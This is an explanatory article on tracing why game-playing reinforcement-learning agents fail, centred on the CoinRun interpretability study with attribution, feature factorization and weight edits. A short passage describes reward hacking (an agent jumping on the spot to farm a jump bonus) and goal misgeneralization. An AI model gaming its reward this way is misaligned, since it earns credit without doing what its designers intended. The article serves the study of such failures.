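# How failures of game-playing AI agents are traced to their causes

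## What counts as a failure and how its cause is traced

Failure analysis of game-playing agents means finding out why a program that plays a game well still loses some levels or matches. Researchers have done it for platform games, mazes, Atari games and Go, and more recently for language models that play puzzle games. Games suit this work because an analyst can record every move, return to any earlier point and continue from there with one thing changed.

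Most of these programs were trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The program is called the agent, and the game is called its environment.

### One small level

In an invented platform level, a figure starts at the left edge of the screen, has to jump over a pit, and finishes by touching a flag on the right. At every time step the agent receives an observation (here the picture on the screen) and chooses an action (here a button: left, right, jump or nothing). The game then produces the next picture and a numerical reward. The reward is 1 for touching the flag and 0 for every other step, including a fall into the pit, which ends the play.

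The return is the total reward the agent collects in one play, often with later reward counted for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, does the reducing. From time step t onwards the return is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t. With a single reward of 1 waiting k steps ahead, the sum shrinks to γ^k. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the figures for γ = 0.99: a final reward 15 steps away is worth 0.86 and one 17 steps away 0.84. Two agents can therefore both reach the flag and still differ in return, because one of them dawdled.

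The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability based on what the agent observes. At the edge of the pit, the policy might give "jump" a probability of 0.97 and "right" 0.03, and the agent then picks an action at random with those probabilities. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates the future return from the current situation. If the figure stands 15 steps from the flag and gets there nine times in ten, the correct estimate is about 0.9 × 0.86, or 0.77. Textbooks define value as the true average return, but a trained agent has only an estimate of it, which can be badly off. A high value one step before a fall may therefore mean that the fall was improbable or that the network failed to detect the pit.

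### Less return than was attainable

A policy is suboptimal if its average return is lower than another policy's would be. Murphy mentions the usual measure of this shortfall, regret, which is roughly the expected reward of a reference policy minus that of the agent's policy.

Failure is judged by average return because a single loss may be due to chance. If a trapdoor in the level opens at random, even the best possible player sometimes falls through it. The judgment also depends on what the agent is compared with, since a player with a map of the whole level can do things that an agent seeing one screenful cannot. For example, two corridors in a maze may look identical from inside but require opposite turns. An agent that responds only to the current picture must then do worse than one that remembers how it got there, which is why designers often feed in the last few frames together or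 use a network that carries a memory from step to step. The agent without a memory has failed compared with the player with the map, but it may have done as well as any policy could with the same view.

The size of a loss in return is a poor guide to its cause. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with language-model agents that do office and programming tasks. If a report file is missing at the end of a run, the calculation may have been too hard, or the agent may have finished it and stopped before saving, and the two faults need different repairs. *LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models that help to train Connect Four players, found that similar returns can also conceal different learning mechanisms. The effect of the help even reversed between training runs that differed only in their random seed, the starting point for a run's random numbers.

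### Seven candidate causes

The table lists the explanations an analyst should consider before settling on one, each with an invented example and a check that helps test it.

| Candidate cause | Example on a platform level | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky sampling of actions | At the pit's edge the policy gives "jump" 97 percent, and the random draw comes out "right". | Replay from the edge many times and count the falls. |
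| Missing information or memory | A sign at the start shows which of two doors is safe, and the agent has only the current screen to go on. | Put the sign beside the doors. |
| Misperception | The network registers a dark stretch of solid floor as a pit, and the figure jumps into the spikes above it. | Recolour the floor. |
| Shortcut | In training a lamp hung over every safe ledge. Now one hangs over a pit, and the figure jumps there. | Move the lamp and leave the ledges alone. |
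| Substitute goal | In training the flag always stood on the highest tower. Now it stands on the ground, and the figure climbs the tower expertly. | Vary the places of flag and tower separately. |
| Blind spot left by training | No training level had ice, and the figure slides off the first icy ledge. | Compare icy levels with dry ones of the same layout. |
| Fault in the test setup | The software that passes on the button presses delivers each one a moment late. | Feed in a recorded run of presses that finished the level before. |

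These causes overlap. An agent may misperceive ice because it never met any in training, so its fall involves both misperception and a blind spot. Misperception describes what happened inside the network during play, while a blind spot describes the agent's training history. Either answer can be correct, depending on whether the analyst wants to predict the next fall or repair the training. A shortcut can also be hard to separate from a substitute goal. The agent in the lamp example still heads for safe ground but has a bad way of recognising it, whereas the tower-climber recognises everything it needs to and competently goes to the wrong place, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The test setup is especially suspect with language models, because they reach a game only through a harness, the software that passes them the game states, stores the history and carries out their moves.

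The lists of causes used in practice tend to be shorter than this and specific to one system. *Apprentice* (2026) repairs hand-programmed expert players for video games and assigns each lost play to one of five causes: a misread game state, a wrong prediction of how the game will move, a hazard missing from the program, an action outside its time window, or planning that does not look far enough ahead. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) splits the player into a language model that describes the scene and another that chooses the move, and the diagnosis must identify which one was at fault. Its instructions also allow a case to be skipped if the target never came into view or the evidence fits both parts equally well. This is sensible because a forced choice would assign a cause even when the record doesn't support one.

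A badly specified reward can lead an agent to earn a high return without doing what the designer wanted, which is called reward hacking. Suppose the designer of the small level adds a reward of 0.1 for every jump to speed up learning. The agent may then jump on the spot until the clock runs out. Murphy describes a similar case, in which a soccer player rewarded for contact with the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly and never try to win. A search for lost return will not find this kind of failure, because no return is lost. To distinguish it from the causes in the table, one can ask whether the behaviour the designer wanted would have earned more reward than the behaviour that occurred. It would have for the tower-climber, since the flag was still worth 1, but not for the agent that jumped on the spot.

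### From a lost level to a tested explanation

Researchers usually collect failures, find the decisive step in each, form an explanation, derive a prediction from it and then intervene.

Collecting failures includes checking that the agent is at fault. Huang and colleagues accept a test only if a reference solution passes it and doing nothing fails it. A separate program then reviews the test for missing requirements and loopholes. For a level of a platform game, the first two checks would require that a recorded sequence of button presses reaches the flag and that standing still does not.

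The next task is to find the decisive step, which may come well before the visible failure. An ordinary program often halts with an error message where it goes wrong, but an agent can carry on, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and the consequences of a bad early decision may surface only many steps later. The decisive step has no single agreed definition. *AgentRx* (2026) takes the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. *Apprentice* looks for the earliest step after which no play could avoid the loss. A third definition, which *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) attributes to an earlier benchmark called Who&When, picks a step where replacing the agent's action with a correct one would have turned failure into success.

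These definitions can identify different steps in the same failure. Suppose the figure drops to a lower path at step 20, passes the only ladder back up at step 35 and dies in a dead end at step 50. The drop is decisive under the *AgentRx* definition, while passing the ladder is decisive under the *Apprentice* definition, because the figure could still have completed the level until then. Both steps fit the third definition, since replacing either action might have saved the play. If the agent draws its actions at random, one successful replay with a corrected step is weak evidence that the step caused the failure. The analyst needs to compare success rates over many replays with and without the correction.

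An explanation of a failure should be specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong. Huang and colleagues require four parts: the action that was mistaken or missing, the point in the task where this happened, the condition that triggered it, and the action that would have corrected it. For a lost platform level, the explanation might be that the character jumped two steps early at the second pit because a lamp hung in front of the edge, and that it should have jumped at the edge. The triggering condition makes this explanation testable. If the lamp is the trigger, the early jump should happen again in other levels with a lamp in front of a pit, and it should disappear from the original level when the lamp is removed.

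*ProbeAgent* automates the test of the first half of that prediction. It builds new tasks that keep the supposed trigger but change the surroundings, and runs the same agent on them. Given at least three such tasks, an error that recurs in two thirds of them or more counts as a behaviour of the agent, and one that recurs in none counts as specific to the original task. Anything in between is weak evidence. The rule is lenient because a task counts as a recurrence if the error appears in any of its runs, normally three. If the runs are independent, an error that occurs at random in one run out of three would pass the threshold on three tasks about 79 percent of the time. More importantly, every new task contains the trigger, so an agent that always jumps early, with or without a lamp, would pass as a confirmed case of jumping early because of lamps. Only testing the other half of the prediction,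 by removing the lamp, can reveal that mistake.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, has automated a similar sequence for language models in general, in a pipeline called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and one model flags unexpected behaviour among them. Another model then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and sampling again to find what causes it.

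### Two causes that always occur together

Déletang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* that experiments are necessary however long one watches an agent. One of their six use cases is a simple illustration of why. An agent enters a maze with a reward pill at one of its two ends. The floor is either grass or sand, and the pill is always at one end when the floor is grass and at the other when it is sand.

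The analysts had two trained agents, A and B, that both went to the pill nearly every time in ordinary play. An agent might do this by going where the pill is, or by using the floor to decide which way to turn and ignoring the pill. More recordings of ordinary play would not show which explanation is right, because ordinary play contains only two of the four possible combinations of floor and pill position, and both explanations predict the same turn in those two. They predict different turns only in the two combinations that never occur.

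The analysts therefore set the floor and the pill's position independently. One agent still followed the pill, while the other followed the floor, even to the end where no pill lay. In the notation of causal analysis, P(turn | grass) is the probability of a particular turn given that the floor is grass, and P(turn | do(grass)) is the probability of that turn when the analyst makes the floor grass. For the agent that follows the pill, the first probability is close to 1 because grass and pill position go together. The second is about one half because the analyst lays the floor without regard to the pill, which is then equally likely to be at either end. For the agent that follows the floor, both probabilities are close to 1.

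The agent that follows the floor produced no failures until somebody separated the two cues. Its first failure would have looked like misperception on the recording, with the agent walking away from a pill in full view.

An intervention means changing one thing in the game or the network and observing whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Changing only one thing is difficult, because a new floor may also alter the brightness of the whole picture, and an unfamiliar combination may disrupt an agent's behaviour simply because it is unfamiliar. A careful analyst therefore also makes changes that should have no effect and checks that they have none.

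Two other tools help in choosing what to change. Attribution divides a network's output among its inputs or its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) to show how much each contributed. A saliency map shows, usually as a heatmap over the screen, which parts of the screen most affect the network's output. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend such methods for finding "Clever Hans" biases, which are habits that a network picked up from accidental correlations. Relying on the floor in the maze would be one such habit. In 2020, analysts studying an agent for the platform game CoinRun began with attribution.

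Both tools go slightly beyond watching the agent, since many versions of them alter the image a little and measure how the output changes. But blurring a pill in the image doesn't test how the agent would respond if the pill were moved. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey et al., 2019) found that saliency maps were commonly used to explain what agents do, but found no body of work that had checked whether they explain it. Comparison between methods is still uncommon. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) counted 238 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, of which 55 compared their explanations with those of another method in the field.

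## Lost levels in CoinRun, traced step by step

CoinRun is a simple platform game with a practically unlimited supply of levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with levels they did not train on. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a strong agent on the game and examined its network, frame by frame, in levels it had lost (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020). Their investigation is an early model for this kind of work, and *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpreting neural networks, lists it as one of two motivating papers for research on reinforcement-learning agents.

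### The game and the agent

In every level, a character starts at the far left and has to collect a single coin at the far right. The level can contain stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, boxes to stand on or walk past, and chasms with lava at the bottom. Touching a hazard kills the character. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A player who makes no mistakes needs between 50 and 500 steps. A program builds each level from a random seed, so an agent cannot rely on memorised routes.

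The only reward in the game is a fixed one for getting the coin. If that reward counts as 1, the value function estimates the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. A value of 95 percent may therefore mean that the agent has a slight risk of dying or that the coin is about 50 steps away.

The agent receives one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character, and nothing from earlier frames. A single image usually doesn't show motion, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner, whose shades give the character's horizontal and vertical velocity. Cobbe and colleagues note that stacked recent frames or a recurrent network, which has a memory, would also provide this information. Hilton and colleagues chose a network without memory so that they would never have to visualise more than one frame at a time. They later blamed many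 of the losses on this lack of memory.

The network has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, followed by layers without that spatial structure. It outputs a value estimate and nine numbers that determine the probabilities of the nine actions. The analysts trained it for around 2 billion time steps with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the value estimate predicted.

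Hilton and colleagues estimate that the trained agent fails around 1 level in 200. In their test on 10,000 levels, however, the failures add up to 0.73 percent, or about 1 in 137. If the true rate were exactly 0.5 percent, 73 failures would be rare, since only 50 would be expected, so the 1 in 200 estimate is probably a little low. At either rate, the agent fails less often than one of the stronger network designs that Cobbe and colleagues tried, which failed about 1.7 percent of the levels it had not met before, after training for 256 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels.

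### Dividing the value estimate among activations

The early layers of the network turn an observation x into activations A(x). The later layers, F, turn those activations into the value estimate, V(x) = F(A(x)). Hilton and colleagues wanted to divide this estimate among the activations to see which parts of the scene had raised it and which had lowered it.

A quick way to do this is to multiply each activation by the gradient of F with respect to it, which is the rate at which the output changes when that activation increases slightly. The product roughly measures the activation's contribution. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used it in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, in an interface for exploring an image classifier, and remarked that almost any other attribution method would also work.

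The quick method can miss credit because it uses the gradient only at the activation's final value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(*a*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *a*). The output rises from 0 to 1 as *a* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At *a* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the quick method assigns no credit to *a*, although *a* produced the entire output. A detector that already responds strongly to an obvious coin could lose its credit in the same way.

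Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole route from a baseline to the actual activations. Hilton and colleagues took the baseline to be zero for every activation and the route to be a straight line. With a = A(x), the attribution to activation i is

attribution_i = a_i × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a_i (αa) dα

where α runs from 0 (all activations switched off) to 1 (all at their actual strength). In the one-variable example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the route and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by a = 2 gives 1, the correct total.

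The attributions always sum to V(x) − F(0). As α increases, all the activations grow together, and F changes at the rate Σ a_i ∂F/∂a_i (αa). Adding up this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F, which is F(A(x)) − F(0), or V(x) − F(0). Adding up each term of the sum separately gives the individual attributions, so they must add up to the same total. Researchers call this property completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which extends the method to neurons inside a network, explains it as a full accounting of the change in the function's value.

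A small example shows the error that averaging corrects. Suppose the later layers multiply two activations, F = a₁·a₂, with a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.5. The output is 0.2, and F(0) is 0. The gradient with respect to a₁ is a₂, which is 0.5 at the end of the route but averages 0.25 along it. Integrated gradients therefore give a₁ a share of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The gradient with respect to a₂ averages 0.2, so a₂ gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The two shares sum to 0.2, which matches the output. Gradient times activation gives each activation 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, for a total of 0.4, twice the output.

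A computer has to approximate the integral by adding up gradients at a finite number of points. Hilton and colleagues used ten, at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In the toy case this gives each activation 0.11, which makes the total 10 percent too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the total within 5 percent of the correct one, and they advise checking the total and adding points if it is off. Ten points may have been enough for the CoinRun network, but small differences between attributions deserve some caution.

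Completeness also doesn't determine how the total is divided. In the toy case, one could raise a₁ first and then a₂. Raising a₁ has no effect while a₂ is zero, so a₁ would receive 0 and a₂ the full 0.2, which still gives the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always gives equal shares to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values, which is a good argument for using it. They also concede that a method that averages over many routes can divide the credit differently, and that preferring one answer may be "somewhat subjective". Olah and colleagues thought, based on their experience with image classifiers, that this dependence on the route was a minor problem for attribution between high-level features.

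The choice of baseline also affects what the attributions mean. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole output. In the CoinRun network, F(0) is of the same order as the average value estimate. If F(0) were 0.90 and the current estimate 0.95, the attributions would account for only the 0.05 difference. The attributions therefore describe what makes this frame better or worse than a blank set of activations, for which the network already predicts success fairly confidently.

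### From channels to named features

Hilton and colleagues applied the method to the third convolutional layer because they found the features at the other layers much harder to make sense of. The layer has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one detector responds at each position. With the usual padding at the edges of the image, each grid is 32 × 32, so the layer produces about 33,000 activations per frame, too many for a person to inspect for every frame of a lost level.

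The analysts reduced them with non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller ones. They sampled a few thousand observations from the agent's play and computed the value attributions for each. They then arranged these in a table with one row for every position in every observation and one column for every channel. If M is the table, the method looks for W and H, both without negative entries, such that

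M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a feature, which is a fixed mixture of channels. The corresponding column of W gives the amount of that feature at each position of each observation. Because no entry is negative, the method can only add features together, not cancel one against another. Olah and colleagues found that groups of neurons obtained under this constraint seemed more independent and easier to interpret, but described the data less compactly.

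Attributions can be negative, but the method works only on non-negative numbers, so each row was split in two. For example, (0.03, −0.02, 0) becomes (0.03, 0, 0), which keeps the positive parts, and (0, 0.02, 0), which keeps the negative parts with the sign dropped. The resulting features were nearly single channels, so in practice the procedure mostly picked out the channels that mattered.

The analysts also tried factorizing the activations, but factorizing the attributions usually produced more relevant features when the number of features was small. A channel may respond strongly to a background pattern that has no effect on the value estimate. Such a channel is prominent in a table of activations but near zero in a table of attributions.

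A feature obtained this way is only a list of 32 weights. To find out what it responds to, Hilton and colleagues found the observations and positions where it was strongest and displayed small image patches from around those positions together. A person then labeled each set of patches. Some sets were clear, with labels such as "Coin" and "Buzzsaw obstacle". Others were mixed, with labels such as "Velocity info or left edge of screen", and one label ends in a question mark.

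A more direct technique starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. In this network, it produced only clouds of colour outside the first layer. The labels therefore depend on the patches from ordinary play that drew the strongest responses. A feature that responds very strongly to buzzsaws and moderately to something more common would still get patches full of buzzsaws. When the analysts searched for the strongest response at each screen position separately, they found that the coin feature also responded to the velocity square in the top left corner when the character was running right at full speed.

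The finished interface replays a level with each feature overlaid on the game image in its own colour, with positive attributions in one panel and negative ones in another. It also shows the network's outputs and the action it sampled at each step. Hilton and colleagues describe a positive attribution as good news, a sign that the coin is within reach, and a negative one as bad news. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter's *Prioritizing research on AI existential safety* thought the achievement was combining the methods and using the result at length, and that none of the methods was especially new.

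### Three lost levels

Using this interface, the analysts examined a few of the lost levels and could usually understand what had happened. They concluded that failures are often due to the network's lack of memory, and that unlucky sampling of actions commonly contributes. They worked through three examples in detail.

One death begins when the character is in mid-air and an enemy moves in front of a buzzsaw, hiding it. While the saw is hidden, the agent moves further right than it safely can. When the enemy moves on and the saw reappears, it is too late to avoid a collision, because the left and right buttons have less effect in the air than on the ground.

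The lack of memory would explain this case well. The saw was on the screen before the enemy covered it, so a player who remembered the previous frames would have known it was there. The network could not use those frames because, by design, its output depends only on the current image. It would take an experiment to show that an agent with memory would have used it to avoid the saw.

Another death depends on the controls. In CoinRun, pressing "up" makes the character jump only after the next action that isn't "up". Pressing "down" straight after "up" cancels the jump, but "down" also makes the character step off a box it is standing on. In the lost level, the character is on a box with an enemy below. The agent presses "down", which Hilton and colleagues interpret as an attempt to delay a jump, and the character steps off the box onto the enemy.

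Lack of memory is a less obvious explanation here, because the character looks different when it is about to jump, so a single image can show the pending jump, the box and the enemy. The agent may have died because it happened to draw an improbable action, or because its policy had not learned to treat "down" differently on a box. The probability of "down" in that frame would help to decide between these explanations. The agent should survive most replays from the same point if the probability was 2 percent, and die in most of them if it was 80 percent. To test the further claim that the agent intended to delay the jump, one could replace the box with solid ground, where "down" can only cancel the jump, and check whether the agent still presses it.

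In the remaining example, the character jumps towards a platform. The picture always stays centred on the character, who rises so high that the platform drops out of the bottom of the frame. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, no platform was in view below the agent at the top of its jump. The agent doesn't move far enough to the right while in the air and misses the landing.

With memory, the agent might have kept steering towards the platform it had seen on the way up. A taller view might have had the same effect even without memory, because the platform would have stayed in sight. Either the lack of memory or the small view could therefore explain this death, and each would need a different fix.

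Hilton and colleagues did not add memory to the agent to test its role. The most direct test would be to train a second agent that receives several recent frames and compare how often each agent dies by running into a hidden saw. Comparing total deaths could mislead, because Cobbe and colleagues found that agents given stacked frames or a recurrent network coped less well with new levels than agents given the painted velocity squares. The second agent might therefore lose more levels overall even if it never ran into a hidden saw.

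An easier test would keep the original agent and change how the level is drawn, but not where anything is or how it moves. The game draws the enemy over the saw, and an analyst could reverse the order so that the saw stays visible throughout. If the agent died because the saw was hidden, it should now stop short of the saw in most replays from the start of the jump. If it still drifts to the right about as often, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

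The three examples are also weak evidence of how common each cause is. The authors describe them as cherry-picked, and say only that they could "usually" explain a failure, without giving a figure. Their 10,000-level test sorts the deaths by what the character ran into: 37 at buzzsaws, 28 at enemies, and 8 with several causes or some other one. Nobody has reported how many of the 37 happened because something was hiding the saw, and an agent that misjudges its jumps near visible saws would produce the same count.

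### Finding errors that cost nothing

A lost level is easy to spot, but a network can also make mistakes from which the agent recovers. To find these, Hilton and colleagues searched long recordings for moments when the value function was wrong, using a quantity that the training algorithm already computes.

The advantage of an action is the return expected after taking it minus the return expected from the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. It is positive for a better-than-average action and negative for a worse one. The true advantage is unknown, so Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed an estimate built from one-step errors. The one-step error at time t is

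δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward, γ the discount factor, and V(s_t) the value estimate in situation s_t. It compares the estimate before the action with the reward and the new estimate one step later. Generalized advantage estimation then adds up the present and later errors, giving less weight to the more distant ones:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, only the first error counts, and the result depends heavily on how accurate the value function is at the next step. With λ = 1, the sum equals the return the agent collected minus the value it predicted, which is unbiased but noisy because everything that happens later in the level affects it. Hilton and colleagues kept the settings from training, γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, so each error counts about 95 percent as much as the one before.

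An unusually high or low result means either that something unexpected happened in the game or that the value estimate was off. The analysts searched for such frames and found two cases in which the network had "hallucinated" an object, as they put it. For a single frame, the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent in one case and dropped from 94 to 85 percent in the other.

The calculation for these two cases is easy to reproduce if the estimate returns to its old level, no reward arrives, and all other one-step errors are set to zero.

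| Frame | Value, upward case | One-step error | Advantage | Value, downward case | One-step error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 0.95 | +0.029 | −0.0004 | 0.94 | −0.091 | −0.006 |
| Odd frame | 0.98 | −0.031 | −0.031 | 0.85 | +0.089 | +0.089 |
| Just after | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

In the upward case, the one-step error at the odd frame is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98, or about −0.031. The error at the frame before is +0.029, but the advantage estimate there also includes the next error, weighted by 0.949, and 0.029 − 0.949 × 0.031 is almost zero. The same cancellation happens in the downward case, where the odd frame gets +0.089. The advantage estimate therefore singles out the frame with the wrong value, whereas the one-step error alone would also flag the frame before it.

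A negative advantage can mean either that the agent did something slightly bad or that the network's prediction for that frame was too high. An analyst has to look at the frame to tell which.

A fatal accident produces a much larger error. If the estimate stays at 0.95 until the character hits a saw, the error at the collision is −0.95, about thirty times the size of the upward blip. This error also lowers the advantages of earlier frames. With the same settings and again no other errors, the advantage ten frames before the collision is still about −0.56. Advantage estimates are therefore good for finding isolated errors in the value function, but they do not by themselves locate the decisive step in a lost level, because a long run of frames before the death all have negative advantages.

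Hilton and colleagues used the attributions to find out what had moved the estimate in the two odd frames. In the frame where the estimate jumped, the coin feature responded strongly to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In the frame where it fell, the buzzsaw feature responded to the character, which was grey-blue and crouching in front of a mottled background. That frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but the character accounted for most of the effect.

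The value estimates alone could not have supplied this explanation, because discounting would also make a correct value function drop from 94 to 85 percent if the coin suddenly moved about 100 steps further away. The attributions identify a specific feature at a specific place on the screen, so the explanation can be tested. If it is right, recolouring the crouching figure in that one frame to match the game's beige, blue or green character and rerunning the network on the image should restore the estimate to about 94 percent. The test needs no replay, since the network's output depends only on the image.

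Such a test would be worthwhile because the attributions were strangest in this frame. Most features had large positive and large negative attributions at the same time, and Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. In unusual frames, a sizeable part of the attribution also lay outside all the features in the interface, which showed it as a separate residual. They suggest this happens because the factorization gives every sampled frame equal weight, so rare frames have little influence on which features it finds. If so, the interface is least complete for the unusual frames that an analyst most wants to examine.

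Both misperceptions lasted one frame and had no effect on what the agent did.

### Attributions with the wrong sign

Coins usually receive a positive attribution and enemies a negative one, as expected. One exception was a frame in which the feature for buzzsaws had a positive attribution at one position and a negative attribution right next to it. It makes little sense to conclude from this that part of a buzzsaw is good for the agent.

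Hilton and colleagues suggest a possible cause, using a toy example. Every CoinRun level ends with a coin and a long wall, so the two come into view together. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they appear. The network could learn to add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or to add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions would give nearly the same estimates in ordinary play, so training would not favor either. But an analyst examining the second version would find that the wall lowers the value estimate.

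The attribution would be accurate in that case, since the network does subtract a point for the wall, but it would be wrong to infer that the network treats walls as a danger. Completeness does not prevent this mistake, because 1 + 1 and 3 − 1 both sum to 2. Even an exact calculation of the integral would not help, because the oddity is in the network.

The problem of the grass and the pill also occurs inside the network, where the division of work an analyst finds may have arisen by chance in one training run. A wall without a coin would raise the estimate by 1 point in one network and lower it by 1 point in the other.

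The same doubt applies to the labels on the features. A feature labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle" may be one of several ways the network detects saws, or it may respond to something that often appears with them. To check, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights and counted the resulting deaths. Other researchers later moved the coin away from the end of the level, and the agents they had trained often ran past it.

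## Checking the CoinRun explanation by editing the network

A label such as "Buzzsaw obstacle" describes when a feature is active, but the agent might not use that feature to choose its moves. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) makes the same distinction for robot controllers, and tests whether a controller uses a feature by holding the feature at a high value while the controller runs. Hilton and colleagues instead removed the buzzsaw feature. If the agent relies on this feature to avoid saws, the edited agent should run into saws more often and otherwise play as before.

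Such checks are uncommon. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2020 count in which researchers had verified only 7 percent of interpretability claims by experiment.

The CoinRun features also needed the check because the analysts had found them by dividing up the value estimate, but the character dies because of its actions. The same layers feed both the value estimate and the choice of button, so a feature could matter a great deal to the estimate while hardly affecting the choice. Counting deaths tests the effect on the character's actions directly.

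### Removing one direction from the activations

At each grid position, the 32 channels of the third layer form a vector a, and a feature is a vector v of 32 weights. To remove the feature, Hilton and colleagues used the projection matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / |v|²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, vvᵀ is the 32 × 32 table of products of v's entries, and |v|² is the sum of their squares. Multiplying a by P gives

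Pa = a − (v·a / |v|²) v

The term in brackets measures how much of the feature the vector a contains, and P subtracts that amount. For example, with two channels, let v = (1, 2) and a = (3, 4). Then v·a is 11 and |v|² is 5, so P subtracts 2.2 × (1, 2) and leaves (0.8, −0.4). The result contains none of the feature, since its dot product with v is 1 × 0.8 + 2 × (−0.4) = 0. P does not change a vector at right angles to v, such as (2, −1).

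The analysts built this subtraction into the weights of the next convolutional layer. That layer processes 5 × 5 patches, with a matrix W for each of the 25 cells that maps input channels to output channels. They replaced every W with PW. Because P is symmetric, (PW)ᵀa equals Wᵀ(Pa), so the edited layer computes what the original would have computed with the feature removed from its input. The change applies everywhere on the screen and in every frame, and requires no further training.

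Each feature was nearly a single channel, so the edit is almost the same as zeroing all the weights that read one channel. Those make up 800 of the layer's 25,600 weights.

### Deaths after each edit

Hilton and colleagues made one edited network for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left. They ran each on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the character had hit. They also ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

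| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature raised deaths from buzzsaws from 37 to 1,276, and removing the enemy feature raised deaths from left-moving enemies from 16 to 469. Each edit barely changed the number of deaths from the other hazard. A general loss of skill cannot explain these results, because it would have raised deaths from every hazard.

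Hilton and colleagues describe the edits as targeted, with no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. This is true of the buzzsaw edit, where the largest other change is a drop from 12 to 8 deaths from right-moving enemies, well within chance. It is harder to accept for the enemy edit, after which deaths from right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97. They point out that enemies can change direction. An enemy may approach from the right, unnoticed by the edited agent, and turn round just before the collision, so that the death is counted as one from a right-moving enemy.

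This explains the whole side effect only if about 85 of the 538 extra deaths from enemies, or 16 percent, involved a late turn. That is possible, but the feature may also help the network detect enemies moving right, which look much the same. An analyst could test which explanation is correct by running the edited agent in a game where enemies never turn. If deaths from right-moving enemies stay near 97, the feature is less specific than its label suggests.

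### How blind the edited agent was

A failure rate of 12.76 percent may seem low for an agent that cannot see saws. But even with invisible saws the original agent lost only 32.20 percent of levels to them, presumably because its usual route often misses them anyway. Measured against that ceiling, the edit achieved

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 39 percent

of the possible increase in saw deaths. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating the procedure on the edited network, and could not get beyond about 50 percent without harming other abilities. They concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

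The network has no residual connections, which in many networks let information skip a layer, so everything the later layers receive about saws has to pass through the third layer. After the edit, this information must pass through that layer's remaining channels. Some of it may be carried by a feature that the analysts labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The sample patches for this feature all contain saws, but it also often responds to platforms without them. If the network detects some saws with channels that it also uses for platforms, removing those channels would spoil the agent's jumps too, which would explain why further editing began to harm the agent's performance.

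A faint signal from another detector may be enough for the agent to avoid most saws, so the 39 percent figure does not measure how much of the network's information about saws this feature carries. If a network had two complete saw detectors, removing either one alone would cause no deaths. A rise in deaths is therefore good evidence that the agent uses a feature, but no rise is poor evidence that it does not.

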